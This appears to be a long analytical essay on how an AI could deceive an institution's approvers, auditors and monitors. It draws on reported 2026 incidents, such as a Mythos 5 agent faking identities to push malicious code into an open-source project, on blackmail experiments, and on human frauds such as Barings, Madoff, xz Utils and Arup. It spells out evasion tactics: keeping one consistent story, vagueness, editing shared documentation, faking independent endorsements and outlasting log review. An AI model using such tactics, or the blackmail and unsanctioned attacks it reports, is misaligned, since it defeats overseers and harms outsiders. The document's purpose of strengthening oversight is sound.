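People in mixed groups are affected too. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) summarizes earlier research finding that people conform less to robots than to other humans on simple visual tasks, but more strongly when the answer is uncertain. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tracked this influence over 40 rounds of a game in which randomly paired players described an abstract shape and could adopt each other's wording. When AIs were one eighth of the group, they mostly adapted to the humans, and the group agreed more than an all-human one did. When they were a third or a half, agreement fell. At three quarters, agreement recovered, but the group now described shapes as the AIs did, listing triangles and squares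 instead of using descriptions such as a sitting rabbit.

The AIs had not planned this. They started with similar wording because of their similar training, and changed it less than the humans changed theirs. Humans at first avoided phrases they thought came from an AI, but gradually adopted them as they became common. Participants had nothing to lose by agreeing on a name for a shape, so the experiment is poor evidence about whether staff would give up a safety rule. It is better evidence about the words they would use to discuss one. If most of a company's risk reports come from copies of one model, its human approvers may come to describe risks as the model does and stop noticing risks the model has no words for.

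All the correlations in these experiments come from honest errors on questions that the researchers chose, but a deceptive AI would choose its own requests. If it can predict its reviewers, it will look for requests like the 5.1% of questions that all nine judges got wrong. Nine reviewers are no better than one at catching such a request, whatever their average correlation. The same applies to human approvers, although an AI would probably find it harder to practice deceiving them than to practice on a model it can run.

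The company's own tests should check whether approvers fail together. Planting false requests with one approver at a time only measures how often each of them fails. If the company sends the same 100 false requests to all three, it should expect all three to approve about one request if their failures are independent and about five if the correlation is 0.3. It could then have a capable model write a second batch designed to get past all three, and compare the results of the two batches.

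## What an AI must know and keep consistent to deceive an institution

To write a request that gets past all three of the software company's approvers, the model needs to know that they see only the engineer's form and that an auditor reads the log afterwards. Suppose it knows about the approvers but not the auditor. On Monday it tells the engineer that a task is impossible offline, although a week earlier it explained to her how it had done a similar task offline. She has forgotten, and the form doesn't mention the earlier conversation, but the auditor can read both conversations in the log.

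Most organizations write down who decides and who reviews, but rarely what each person happens to know. The network specialist may have copied the relevant documentation onto the isolated network last month, so a claim that the model can't access it would look false to him but plausible to everyone else. At Minot, an adversary could have learned the whole handling procedure from the rulebook, but not that a maintenance chief would remember which pylons had been through her shop.

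Nobody writes down most of the links between people. The security officer may have lunch with the auditor, or everyone may phone the same sceptical engineer when something looks odd. A human con artist who works in the building learns these things without trying, but a model that sees only the text people send it may never learn them.

### One story or several

An AI could tell each person whatever would persuade that person, but those people might talk to each other. Suppose it tells ten employees ten incompatible stories, and each of the 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs has a 2% chance (an invented figure) of comparing notes closely enough to notice. If the pairs are independent, the chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.98⁴⁵, or about 60%. With three employees there are only three pairs, and the chance is about 6%.

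The AI is harder to catch if it tells fewer versions of its story. If five of the ten employees hear one story and five hear another, only 25 pairs can find a contradiction, and the chance that any of them does falls to 40%. If nine hear one story and the tenth hears another, the chance is 17%. If all ten hear the same story, nobody can catch the AI this way. Comparing notes then helps the AI, because each person hears the story again from a trusted colleague.

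If an AI tells everyone in an institution the same story, the story has to fit what each of them knows. If each employee has a 5% chance of knowing a fact that contradicts it, the chance that at least one of them does is 14% with three employees and 40% with ten. The AI can lower these chances by being vague, since a vague claim contradicts fewer facts. The institution can prevent this by using forms that require specific, checkable claims.

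The AI can also vary its emphasis without contradicting itself. It might talk to the engineer about the deadline and to the security officer about how narrow the connection is. If the two compare what it told them, they will find only that it has several good reasons. If one of those reasons is false, they will discover that only by checking it.

People also compare notes much less than they could. The groups in the hiring experiment usually failed to pool their facts. A company can do the comparing for its staff. If ten employees each write down what the model told them, one person can compare all 45 pairs of answers by reading them side by side once.

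### How long the story has to last

A lie has to last only as long as the AI needs it. If the AI only needs one connection opened, it may not matter that the auditor finds out afterwards. If it needs the company's trust for years while hiding its real goal, the risk that old logs will expose it grows over time. With a 3% chance each month that somebody rereads the right page and sees what is wrong, the chance of discovery within two years is about 52%.

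Rereading also improves over time, because newer tools can search older records. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs in 2026 and found three incidents in which its models had acted against real organizations. In a later and larger search, Anthropic had Claude read 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged, more than any human staff could have read. Claude found four known incidents again and nothing else as serious. An AI that lies today can't know what tools will detect two years from now. That might deter it from a long deception, but not from a quick one that succeeds before anyone looks.

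Staff turnover can expose an AI's deception or entrench it. A new approver may ask why the model has a permission that earlier approvers stopped thinking about. She may also accept the model's false statement as settled because it is in her predecessor's files. After two or three such handovers, nobody remembers that the claim came from the model. Recording the source of each claim would prevent this, though it is tedious.

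The AI's own memory is also limited. A long task can exceed what a model can process at once, so developers have it summarize its work and continue from the summary, a process called compaction. During a cyber test in July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the British government, saw a model's summary wrongly describe real people as simulated (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*).

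A human liar can remember the truth without writing it down. A model that has to continue a lie after compaction must either note in its summary that the story is false, where an overseer may read it, or write the false version and risk losing track of the truth. A very capable model might avoid this problem with innocent-looking wording that it could decode later, or by inferring each time what it must have been doing, but both seem harder than remembering.

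### Guessing whether anyone believes it

In the box game, the AI player sees each reply and can change its approach within seconds. A model that deals with approvers through a form gets a yes or a no, perhaps days later. Silence could mean that the approvers believe the model, that one of them is away, or that the security team is investigating and has told everyone to act normally.

A company can refuse a model's requests without giving detailed reasons, which leaves the model unsure why it was refused. This also prevents an honest model from correcting a real misunderstanding. One compromise is to give the reasons to the engineer and let her decide how much to pass on, but she may be the person the model has already fooled.

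### What makes the task easier

So far, everything the model knows about the company has come from the engineer. But companies keep extensive records and increasingly want AI to work with them. An employee reads her own mail and her own team's files, but a model that summarizes every department's mail, takes minutes and schedules meetings may read more than any employee does. It could learn from calendars that the security officer has lunch with the auditor.

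A model with access to all these documents may still be unable to draw on them in a single conversation. Many systems start each conversation without memory of earlier ones, and a company can limit what each copy of the model may read. Separation of duties suggests that the copy that writes requests shouldn't be able to read the approvers' mail.

A model that maintains the documentation could go further by changing the page that lists which outside services are safe. All three approvers could then look up the answer separately and find the same false entry, so the AI would no longer have to keep its story consistent with each of them. One mistaken document had the same effect at Minot, with no adversary involved. But anyone who spots the false entry can correct it for everyone at once, and the page's history, if the company keeps one, shows who made the change.

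Human conspirators must agree on a story and stick to it under separate questioning. Copies of one model might give the same false answer without any agreement, because they reason alike. But they might also improvise different details, so questioning several copies separately is still worth the small effort.

### Games with a hidden liar

In *Hoodwinked*, O'Gara (2023) tested part of this task by putting language models in a text game where players try to escape from a house while one of them secretly kills the others. After each murder, the survivors talk and vote on whom to banish. The killer must account for its movements to players who may have seen it elsewhere. More advanced models outperformed smaller ones as the killer in 18 of 24 comparisons, apparently because they talked better in the discussions, not because they made different moves.

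Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) tested 18 models in a similar game, *Among Us*. Models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results, tended to be much better at deceiving than at detecting deception. This should concern a company that plans to use such models as reviewers. The researchers also trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity, which detected deceptive statements very reliably. An AI can't persuade such a classifier to trust it, although a model trained against the classifier might learn to evade it.

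These games test whether a liar can tell one story to people who know different things, but they leave out most of the other difficulties of deceiving an institution. Everyone hears the same discussion, the liar immediately sees how the others react to its story, and nobody rereads the conversation a month later. The models tested are also old by now, so the results probably understate what current models can do.

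### A threat to one executive

An AI with access to a company's email can search it for secrets as well as schedules. In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* experiments (2025), researchers gave 16 models from several developers control of an email account at an invented company. A model could learn from the messages that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down at 5 p.m. that day. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of trials, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Telling the models not to do such things reduced the blackmail but didn't eliminate it.

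The researchers acknowledged that the set-up was artificial. They had left the model few other ways to avoid the shutdown and had placed the important facts close together, which may have made blackmail look like the obvious next step in the story. When prompted to consider whether it was in a test, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the trials where it concluded that the situation was real and in under 7% of those where it concluded that it was being tested. Anthropic later reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in these scenarios, but that model also often recognized when it was being tested.

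These rates measure how often models tried inducement, not how often it would work. The trial ended when the model sent its threat, so nobody learned whether the executive would have given in. He was also an ideal target, because he had a private reason to keep quiet and largely controlled the shutdown. To threaten the software company's approvers, the model would need to find a secret about each of them, and a single approver willing to accept embarrassment could expose the whole attempt. Its wide reading of the company's mail would help it find the secrets but would not stop an approver from reporting the threat.

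### False reviewers on a public page

In the same cyber test of July 2026, an AI used invented people to pressure a real person. AISI had asked seven models to find a protected piece of data in a simulated company network, and ran the exercise 122 times. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, in 10 of those runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations on the live internet.

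AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The 17 came from nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), and the other two came from one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 runs. Many of the 19 were part of one long effort by one Mythos 5 agent. The Hacker News cautions against using these counts to compare the two models, because AISI's report doesn't establish that it tested them under matching conditions.

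The test conditions made this behavior more likely. To measure what the models could do, AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. It hadn't told the agents to leave real people alone. In some runs, wrong instructions from AISI also led the agent to believe that the task had no permitted solution. But AISI notes that agents sometimes behaved this way even with the right instructions. These agents had no need to escape, unlike the OpenAI agents that broke out of a closed test and into the company Hugging Face that month.

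In the worst run, the Mythos 5 agent searched the internet for anything connected with the exercise and settled on two software developers who had nothing to do with it. It wrongly concluded that malicious code in a program one of them maintained would eventually reach a machine inside the test. It then submitted a change to that program that hid the malicious code, and spent about 34 hours trying to get the change accepted.

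The program's maintainer was a lone gatekeeper. The agent studied the maintainers' public profiles and wrote to them under false names. The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests* reports that it switched to Danish for a Danish speaker. But the discussion of the change was on a public page, so the agent couldn't choose who read it.

One reader was Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old computer science student in Texas. More than 20 employers had turned him down for internships, and he was looking for projects to improve his record, according to a Reuters report that NDTV published as *AI Agent Lied To A Student, And Then Created 'Fake Persona'*. He found the malicious code and posted a warning. The agent replied that the change was harmless, rewrote it to remove the evidence, and at one point claimed the harmful part was accidentally left over from private testing.

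The agent then used a second account to pose as an ordinary user of the program, writing that it had reviewed the code and found nothing wrong. It used the first account to thank the second for its independent verification. According to AISI's summary of the agent's reasoning, described in The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers*, the agent had timed its endorsements to look like independent feedback.

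Demir did not know he was arguing with an AI. SC Media reports that he began to doubt his conclusion when two accounts contradicted him. He then ran the code in an isolated environment, used Claude to help him evaluate it, and confirmed that he had been right. The maintainer closed the change for security reasons. AISI found no evidence that the attempt had caused real-world harm.

The second account put Demir in roughly the position of Asch's student when two people gave wrong answers, except that here one liar supplied both. The attackers who pressed the maintainer of xz Utils, a widely used compression tool, also used several identities. A company that knows its own approvers doesn't have this particular problem, since the AI can't add a fourth member to the committee. But the AI could still make up a satisfied customer or an outside expert, and the approvers might not check whether that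 person exists.

The agent knew who would make the decision but did not anticipate one of the people who would read the record. Demir had no official role, so researching the maintainers would not have revealed him. He could test the code itself, so he didn't need to decide which account sounded more honest. Anyone reading the record could also compare the agent's changing explanations.

However, the public page gave the agent feedback that a form would not have. Each time someone exposed its code, the agent could read the objection and try again, and it went through three versions. If Demir had warned the maintainer privately, the agent would have had less feedback to use, but everyone else who read the page would have gone unwarned.

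Agents in other runs showed how copies might coordinate without a plan. One left public messages offering to work with any other agent on the same challenge and explaining how to use its accounts. The Hacker News reports that agents in three other runs found and used this access, and that one of them ran on a different company's model. An overseer would have been wrong to assume that separate runs were independent.

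AISI was slow to notice the unsanctioned behaviour, although no agent had to deceive its staff. The behaviour began on 25 July, but nobody was watching the agents' actions in real time. On the morning of 28 July, the institute's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system, and staff stopped every run within an hour. An institution with capable staff who react quickly can still leave an AI unwatched for several days, during which it doesn't need to deceive anyone. AISI concedes that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people's vigilance.

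### Whether the agent knew it was lying

It is unclear whether the agent was deceiving people in the ordinary sense. It invented the accounts and their opinions, but it often wrote in its reasoning that the maintainer was a simulated character in the exercise. AISI's first analysis couldn't settle the question, partly because it relied on a smaller model's summaries of the agent's reasoning. According to The Record, the smaller model at one point refused to continue, on the grounds that it wouldn't help with social engineering.

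AISI and Anthropic each published a further investigation on 23 October. Järviniemi and colleagues at AISI had access to the full reasoning. In a simulation with no internet connection, they restarted Mythos 5 from the point just before it submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information to its summary. These suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the internet was real. In some trials the model resumed the task, and in others the researchers only asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

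With about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. When it resumed the task, it continued the attack in all 25 trials, even with all 16 additions. The researchers then added a section to the summary that explicitly told it not to attack, and it still attacked in three of 25 trials. Several other models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people.

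Järviniemi and colleagues also examined how Mythos 5 argued that the maintainer wasn't real, and identified 15 kinds of invalid reasoning across the models. In 90% of its answers, for instance, Mythos 5 treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was a planted character, although many human programmers keep such files. Every invalid argument the researchers found favoured the conclusion that would let the model continue. They call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training rewarded completing tasks, but they didn't have enough information about the training to confirm it.

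This weakens the argument that deceiving an institution is hard because the AI has to keep two stories apart. An AI that believes its own excuse has only one story, and it writes that story in the log. After a separate incident, Anthropic concluded that its monitor would probably have missed the behaviour because the model's reasoning made its actions look justified. The auditor at the software company might read every word the model wrote and find an agent that seems to sincerely think nobody is at risk.

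The gap between what the model did and what it said under questioning suggests a simple check. A company could occasionally pause a long task, ask a copy of the model direct questions, and compare the answers with what the working model is doing. Without the added information, Mythos 5 mostly failed to say that the attack was harmful and out of bounds, and the longer it worked, the more often it said that the maintainer was simulated. The questioner would therefore do better to start early and supply facts from outside the model's own summary. The check could still miss an AI that was lying deliberately, which could give answers that matched its story.

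Other models do this less often. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the incident from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0–13% for three other models. AISI's team also built 100 similar simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of trials, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The other four models did so in 1% or less.

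Three of those four are Claude models newer than Mythos 5. Their figures were low, but they were also much more likely to suspect that somebody was testing their alignment, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 had been in the blackmail scenarios. The researchers couldn't tell how much of the improvement came from that suspicion. Astra poses a different difficulty because it stated in 89% of trials that the results it was getting were fabricated. It may have been right to think that nobody would be hurt, but the attack was still outside its instructions.

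Both investigations come from organizations with a stake in the result, since AISI ran the test and Anthropic built the model. In August, AISI said it intended to have METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, review the incident. When AISI (2026) introduced the October investigation as part of its continuing work on the case, its researchers were still sharing the transcripts with METR.

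## How human deceivers have fared against organizations

As far as anyone knows, no AI has yet spent years deceiving a company or government agency, but many people have. The organizations they deceived often investigated and published what had gone wrong. These cases of fraud and infiltration are therefore the closest available evidence of how a determined liar fares against staff who have rules, separate duties and logs.

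### What fraud examiners count

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) is a professional body whose members investigate people who cheat the organizations they work for. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), the 14th edition of its Report to the Nations, collects 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. The median fraud cost $104,000, and the median time to detection was 12 months.

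Separation of duties forces a dishonest clerk to find an accomplice. At least two people took part in 49% of these cases, and the accomplice was sometimes a supplier or customer rather than a colleague. The median loss was $55,000 for one perpetrator, $125,000 for two and $324,000 for three or more. ACFE suggests that people working together can get round more controls, which is plausible, but a bigger opportunity may also need more people.

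The median time to detection was 12 months whatever the number of perpetrators, even though any member of a larger group could slip up or talk. Larger groups took money faster, at about $27,000 a month for three or more people compared with $4,600 for one. An institution probably shouldn't count on a large group giving itself away.

Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, nearly three times as many as internal audit (15%). More than half of the tips came from employees, and almost a third from customers and suppliers. Like these tipsters, the maintenance chief at Minot and the student who spotted the Mythos 5 agent's malicious code were not official checkers, but each knew something that didn't fit.

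ACFE also claims that employees with fraud training were more than twice as likely to submit a tip that exposed a fraud, because 71% of the employees who submitted one had been trained. But 67% of the victim organizations trained their employees, so trained staff would have sent most of the tips even if the training did nothing. The two percentages suggest an advantage of roughly 20%. A company that wants more tips should probably train its staff, but it shouldn't expect the number to double.

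These figures don't measure how often fraud succeeds. ACFE asked each examiner about the largest case they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025, and accepted only completed investigations where the examiner was reasonably sure who was responsible. The data therefore leave out frauds that nobody noticed and attempts that a clerk refused on the first day. The 12-month median also excludes frauds that are still running.

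Even the share of frauds with accomplices, 49% of detected cases, could be far off. The true share would be about 66% if lone frauds are twice as likely to come to light as joint ones, and 32% if joint frauds are twice as likely to come to light.

The examiners also named the main weakness behind each fraud. In 33% of cases the organization lacked internal controls, in 19% somebody overrode an existing control, and in 18% managers hadn't reviewed the work. Individual cases can be divided in a similar way. An organization may never have separated the relevant duties, or may have separated them among people who check nothing. It may also have separated them properly and still lose, because the deceiver fools one person about what the others have agreed to.

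### Barings

In 1992 the London bank Barings sent Nick Leeson to trade on the Singapore futures exchange for one of its subsidiaries. According to Human Factors 101's *Barings Bank*, he opened error account 88888 to record the mistakes of inexperienced traders. Staff should have closed it out every day. Over the next two years Leeson used it to hide his own trading losses.

The bank made this easier in June 1993 by promoting Leeson to general manager. He now ran both trading and the back office, where settlement staff confirm what the traders bought and sold and arrange payment. An independent person running the back office would have had a good chance of seeing that one account held a large and growing loss. Because Leeson held both jobs, he could make a trade and then decide how the office recorded it.

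Barings had never properly separated trading from settlement. Its own internal auditors visited Singapore in 1994, pointed out that Leeson controlled both, and recommended a change. He kept both jobs, and the London office kept sending money to support trading that it believed carried little risk. According to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995), administrators took over the parent company on 26 February 1995.

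Finance Train's *Barings Bank*, a digest of the official inquiry, lists external auditors, supervisors and regulators who had failed to detect the bank's true position. Opening a House of Lords debate on the inquiry in July 1995, Lord Eatwell cited "a total management failure" alongside Leeson's concealed trading (Hansard, 1995). The outside overseers were at a disadvantage because much of what they could check came from an office that Leeson ran.

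The software company would repeat this mistake if it let the model use the network connection and also write the only log of what it did there. Even if the company hired ten more auditors to read the log, they would all be reading the model's version of events. Having a separate machine record the traffic would help more than the extra auditors.

### Madoff and the SEC

Bernard Madoff, a well-known New York financier, told clients he was investing their money while he ran a Ponzi scheme, which pays earlier investors with money from later ones. By the time he confessed in December 2008, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investment firms, had looked at his business several times.

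The SEC's inspector general, Kotz (2009), told a Senate committee in *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* that between 1992 and 2008 the agency received six substantive complaints that raised serious doubts about Madoff. One complainant wrote three times, and his 2005 version, titled "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud", listed about 30 warning signs. The SEC responded to the complaints with three examinations and two investigations. Kotz concluded that a competent inquiry at any time in those 16 years could have exposed the scheme.

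The decisive check was quite simple. If Madoff was trading, other organizations would have records of the trades, and somebody had to ask them. SEC staff came close to doing this again and again:

- In 1992, examiners wanted records kept by the Depository Trust Company, a central body that holds shares for financial firms. They got the records from Madoff instead of from the company.
- In the examination that began in 2004, the team drafted a letter asking a securities industry body for trading data. They never sent it, on the grounds that the data would take too long to review.
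- In the 2005 examination, an assistant director asked a financial institution that Madoff claimed to use for certain trades. It replied that his account showed no activity for the period. The assistant director didn't follow this up, and the examiners later testified that they never saw the reply.
- In the investigation that began in 2006, staff asked the same industry body whether Madoff held any options on a particular date. He held none, and they took no further steps.

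The 2004 and 2005 examinations, one run from Washington and the other from New York, overlapped, and at first neither team knew about the other. According to the SEC Office of Inspector General's *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities* (2009), the Washington team had not entered its examination in the agency's tracking system, and its group regularly neglected to do so. The New York team found out in May 2005 from Madoff, who told them that another team already had the information they wanted.

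Even then, the teams hardly combined what they knew. The Washington team sent its papers to New York that June without any findings, conclusions or list of open questions. Both teams also lacked experience verifying investment returns. The SEC employed specialists who would have known to check the returns and confirm who held the assets, but neither team asked them for help. The groups in the hiring experiment failed in much the same way.

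For a while, Madoff knew more about the SEC's inquiries than either of its two teams did, because he was the only person talking to both. An AI that works with every department of a company could easily be in the same position. It might learn from the security team's questions what the network team hasn't told them.

The SEC had divided its oversight among offices and successive teams, but this added little independent checking because all five inquiries tested Madoff's story largely by asking him. Staff caught him in contradictions, asked him to explain, and accepted answers that Kotz calls seemingly implausible.

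Part of the explanation is how Madoff treated the examiners. *Inspector General Concludes Madoff Investigation Bungled and Bungled and Bungled and Bungled*, from the law firm Cooley, describes him telling stories, dropping names and becoming extremely agitated when junior examiners asked for documents he didn't want to hand over. He told them he was on the shortlist for next SEC chairman. A senior examiner reminded a junior one that Madoff was powerful and well connected.

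This looks like capture, but Kotz found no evidence that financial or other improper connections had influenced the examiners. Inexperience and deference seem to have been enough to cause it.

In a prison interview with Kotz, reported by Lincoln Daily News (2009), Madoff recalled investigators asking in May 2006 which account he used to clear certain trades. He gave them a number and thought it was "the end game, over", but nobody called to check the number.

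The failed inquiries also strengthened the fraud. When potential investors hesitated, Madoff told them that the SEC had examined him, which reassured people who might otherwise have stayed away. A model's record of passing three reviews could reassure a fourth reviewer in the same way. The log should therefore record what each reviewer tested as well as the approval.

Several private firms did better than the SEC, although they had no legal power to demand information. They looked at the same warning signs and decided not to invest. They may have had more expertise, but their decision was also easier, because an investor with doubts can decline to invest, while an SEC examiner has to build a case against a prominent man. The position of the approvers at the software company is much more like the investors', if the company lets them refuse a request without proving that something is wrong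 with it.

### A second maintainer for xz Utils

Some deceivers get through an organization's checks by becoming one of the checkers. In early 2024, an attacker who had become a maintainer of the compression tool xz Utils nearly used it to compromise a large part of the internet.

Lasse Collin had maintained the program for years, largely alone. In 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending him useful improvements. In 2022 several other accounts complained on the project's public mailing list that Collin was too slow and should let someone else take over. Investigators widely suspect that these accounts belonged to the same operation. Collin replied that the program was an unpaid hobby project and that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do. Jia Tan gradually became a co-maintainer, with the power to publish new versions.

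In February 2024 Jia Tan published a version with a hidden back door that could have let the attacker take control of many of the servers that used it. Part of the malicious code was in the packaged release but not in the project's public repository, so anyone who reviewed only the repository would have missed that part.

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who worked on a database program, had no role in the project. He noticed that logins to a test machine were using a lot of processor time and taking about half a second longer than they should. He traced the delay to xz and published a warning on a security mailing list on 29 March 2024, adding that he was not a security researcher. By then several Linux distributions had included the bad version in their test releases, but it had not reached most of the stable releases that companies rely on.

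Adding a second maintainer, which on paper improved the project's oversight, gave the attacker a way in and gave Collin no veto, because either maintainer could publish a release alone. Requiring both to approve each release would have helped only if Collin had the time and energy to check Jia Tan's work. Everyone who wanted the program maintained was relying on one tired volunteer, and the attacker offered him the help he needed. A company that lets a model take over its most overworked reviewer's tasks might want to check who suggested it, in case it was the model.

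The attacker was also patient, using the account for more than two years of mostly useful work before the back door appeared. The Mythos 5 agent spent about 34 hours on its attempt and failed. Its failure is not very reassuring, since the slower attack came much closer to success and was stopped only because someone unusually curious looked into a half-second delay. Nobody knows how many similar attacks have gone unnoticed.

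### False colleagues at Arup

In January 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message about a confidential transaction, supposedly from the company's chief financial officer in Britain. The employee suspected a fraud but then joined a video call with fake versions of the financial officer and several other colleagues. The employee sent about HK$200 million (roughly $25 million) to five bank accounts in 15 transfers, and discovered the fraud only after checking with head office.

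The Hong Kong police said the fraudsters had prepared the video in advance from existing footage. The fake colleagues mostly gave orders and didn't hold a real conversation. Arup said nobody had broken into its internal systems.

The employee first did what companies ask of their staff, which is to distrust an odd message and seek confirmation from other people. The fraudsters then faked that confirmation. They didn't have to persuade the financial officer or anyone else on the call, only to convince one employee that the others had already agreed.

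This bypasses separation of duties without defeating any of the people who hold the duties. At the software company, the model wouldn't need to get past three approvers if the technician who connects the cable accepted an email saying that all three had signed. A fourth approver wouldn't stop that attack, and a second technician would help only if he confirmed the approvals himself.

The best defence is to confirm consent through a channel that the person asking didn't supply. Arup, for example, could have called the financial officer on a number from its own directory before sending any money. The software company could have its approvers sign with cryptographic keys, and build the connection so that it stays closed without three valid signatures. This can prevent false claims about what an approver decided, though an approver could still be persuaded to sign.

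### What carries over to an AI

Human deceivers have limited time and attention. The people behind the xz backdoor had to run several identities, and the Arup fraudsters relied on a prepared video that left no room for questions. One AI could write as the helpful contributor, the impatient users and the independent reviewer in the same minute, and keep notes on what each had said. A scam that now takes a team months to prepare could take so little effort that attackers could try it on every employee.

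Knowledge of the organization seems to help deceivers as well. In ACFE's data, the median loss was $50,000 when the main perpetrator had worked there for less than a year and $200,000 when they had worked there for more than ten. Owners and executives took a median of $475,000 over 23 months, while ordinary employees took $50,000 over eight. Long-serving staff tend to have more authority, so these figures don't separate the effect of knowledge from the effect of authority. But a model that reads every department's mail could have as much information about the company in its first week as an employee has after ten years, although the company can still withhold the authority.

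A dishonest clerk who tries to recruit a colleague also risks being reported, but copies of one model may not need to recruit each other. If one copy reviews the others' work, the company is in roughly the same position as the xz Utils project after Jia Tan became a co-maintainer.

An AI would also lack some of the habits that give people away. Examiners noticed at least one behavioural warning sign in 84% of ACFE's cases, most often living beyond one's means, followed by financial difficulties. A model has no personal finances, so colleagues who rely on such signs would have nothing to report.

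Fraud for money is also hard to sustain because the money eventually has to come from somewhere, a weakness that an AI's deception might not share. Leeson's losses grew until they destroyed the bank. Madoff confessed after the financial crisis led clients to ask for far more than he had. A model that lies about what it will do with a network connection has no shortfall to cover. The xz back door is the closer comparison, since it also created no shortfall and could have stayed in place for years.

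The people running an AI have powers the SEC never had over Madoff, who could get angry, withhold documents and send the examiners away. A company can stop a model in the middle of a task and question a copy of it, as AISI's researchers did with Mythos 5. It can also give the model the same request a hundred times with different facts and see when the answer changes. The model depends on its overseers for computing power, access and often memory, unless it has found a way to get these elsewhere.

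A company can also log every conversation with its model. When senior SEC staff first called Madoff about a planned examination, nobody made a clear record of who took part or what they discussed. But the SEC did have some of the most important evidence in its own files, including the reply that Madoff's account showed no activity. After he confessed, Kotz and his staff searched about 3.7 million emails, interviewed 122 people and worked out what had happened in about eight months. AI reviewers could do much of this searching while a deception is still going on, as long as the model under review can't mislead them too.

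Job rotation and mandatory holidays are old controls against fraud, and they may be easier to apply to an AI than to a person. Some organizations use them partly because a fraud that needs daily attention tends to be exposed when somebody else does the work. Only 27% of the victim organizations in ACFE's report did so. They detected frauds after a median of eight months, compared with 12 months for the others, although they may also have been more careful in general. The software company could take its model out of service for a week, give the work to a model from a different developer, and ask the replacement to list every permission and exception that it can't explain from the records.

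## Whether oversight of AI has the features the argument assumes

The software company's arrangement combines joint consent, divided duties, a log that somebody reads and an alarm that stops the model. Laws, company policies and contracts now provide some version of each for real AI systems, but rarely all four for the same system. These safeguards have been especially weak in developers' own research, where new models run first.

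### What the rules require

European law already contains a rule of joint consent. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, including many used in hiring, policing and critical infrastructure. Gaube and colleagues describe its purpose as reducing the risks that technical safeguards can't eliminate. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) notes that overseers must be able to, among other things, watch for anomalies, guard against their own tendency to trust the system too much, and override its output.

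One person can usually meet these requirements alone. The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. An organization may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. EU or national law can waive this check as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, and police and border agencies are probably among the most likely users of these systems.

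The requirement to verify separately doesn't allow the second reviewer to simply trust the first. But the two reviewers still aren't fully independent, because both start from the match the system proposed. Mitchell and colleagues cite research showing that people are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own. A reviewer who had to pick the right face from several, without knowing which one the system had chosen, would provide a more independent check.

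These duties don't bind anyone yet. Amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists as high-risk, including biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. Even then, a developer that tests an unreleased model on its own computers will mostly fall outside Article 14, however capable the model is.

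The US federal government relies on a voluntary commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies signed in September 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the companies pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that nobody had settled who would pay these outsiders, how much they could see or whom they would report to. A company can also partner with an evaluator without giving it a vote on any of its decisions.

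### Who can refuse at a developer

OpenAI describes part of its approval structure in its August 2026 technical report on the Hugging Face incident. A Safety Advisory Group of safety leaders from across the company assesses what a frontier model can do and whether the safeguards are adequate, then makes recommendations to OpenAI's leadership. The Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, provides independent oversight of the company's safety and security practices.

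This arrangement separates assessment from decision, but it isn't multi-party approval as in the worked example, because leaders who receive a recommendation can go ahead without the group's consent. They are also responsible for the company's commercial success, which puts them closer to the engineer who wants her task finished than to the security officer. The board committee might stop them, but the report doesn't specify when the committee would step in or whether it has ever overruled them.

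The structure was also of little use in July, because the model that caused most of the trouble was a research prototype that a small number of OpenAI staff used internally, and it was not intended for release. A company can require many people to agree before it sells a model but far fewer before a researcher runs it in a test. OpenAI now plans to specify who can pause an activity, isolate a system, notify outsiders or approve a restart after an incident of this kind.

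### Four warnings before the response

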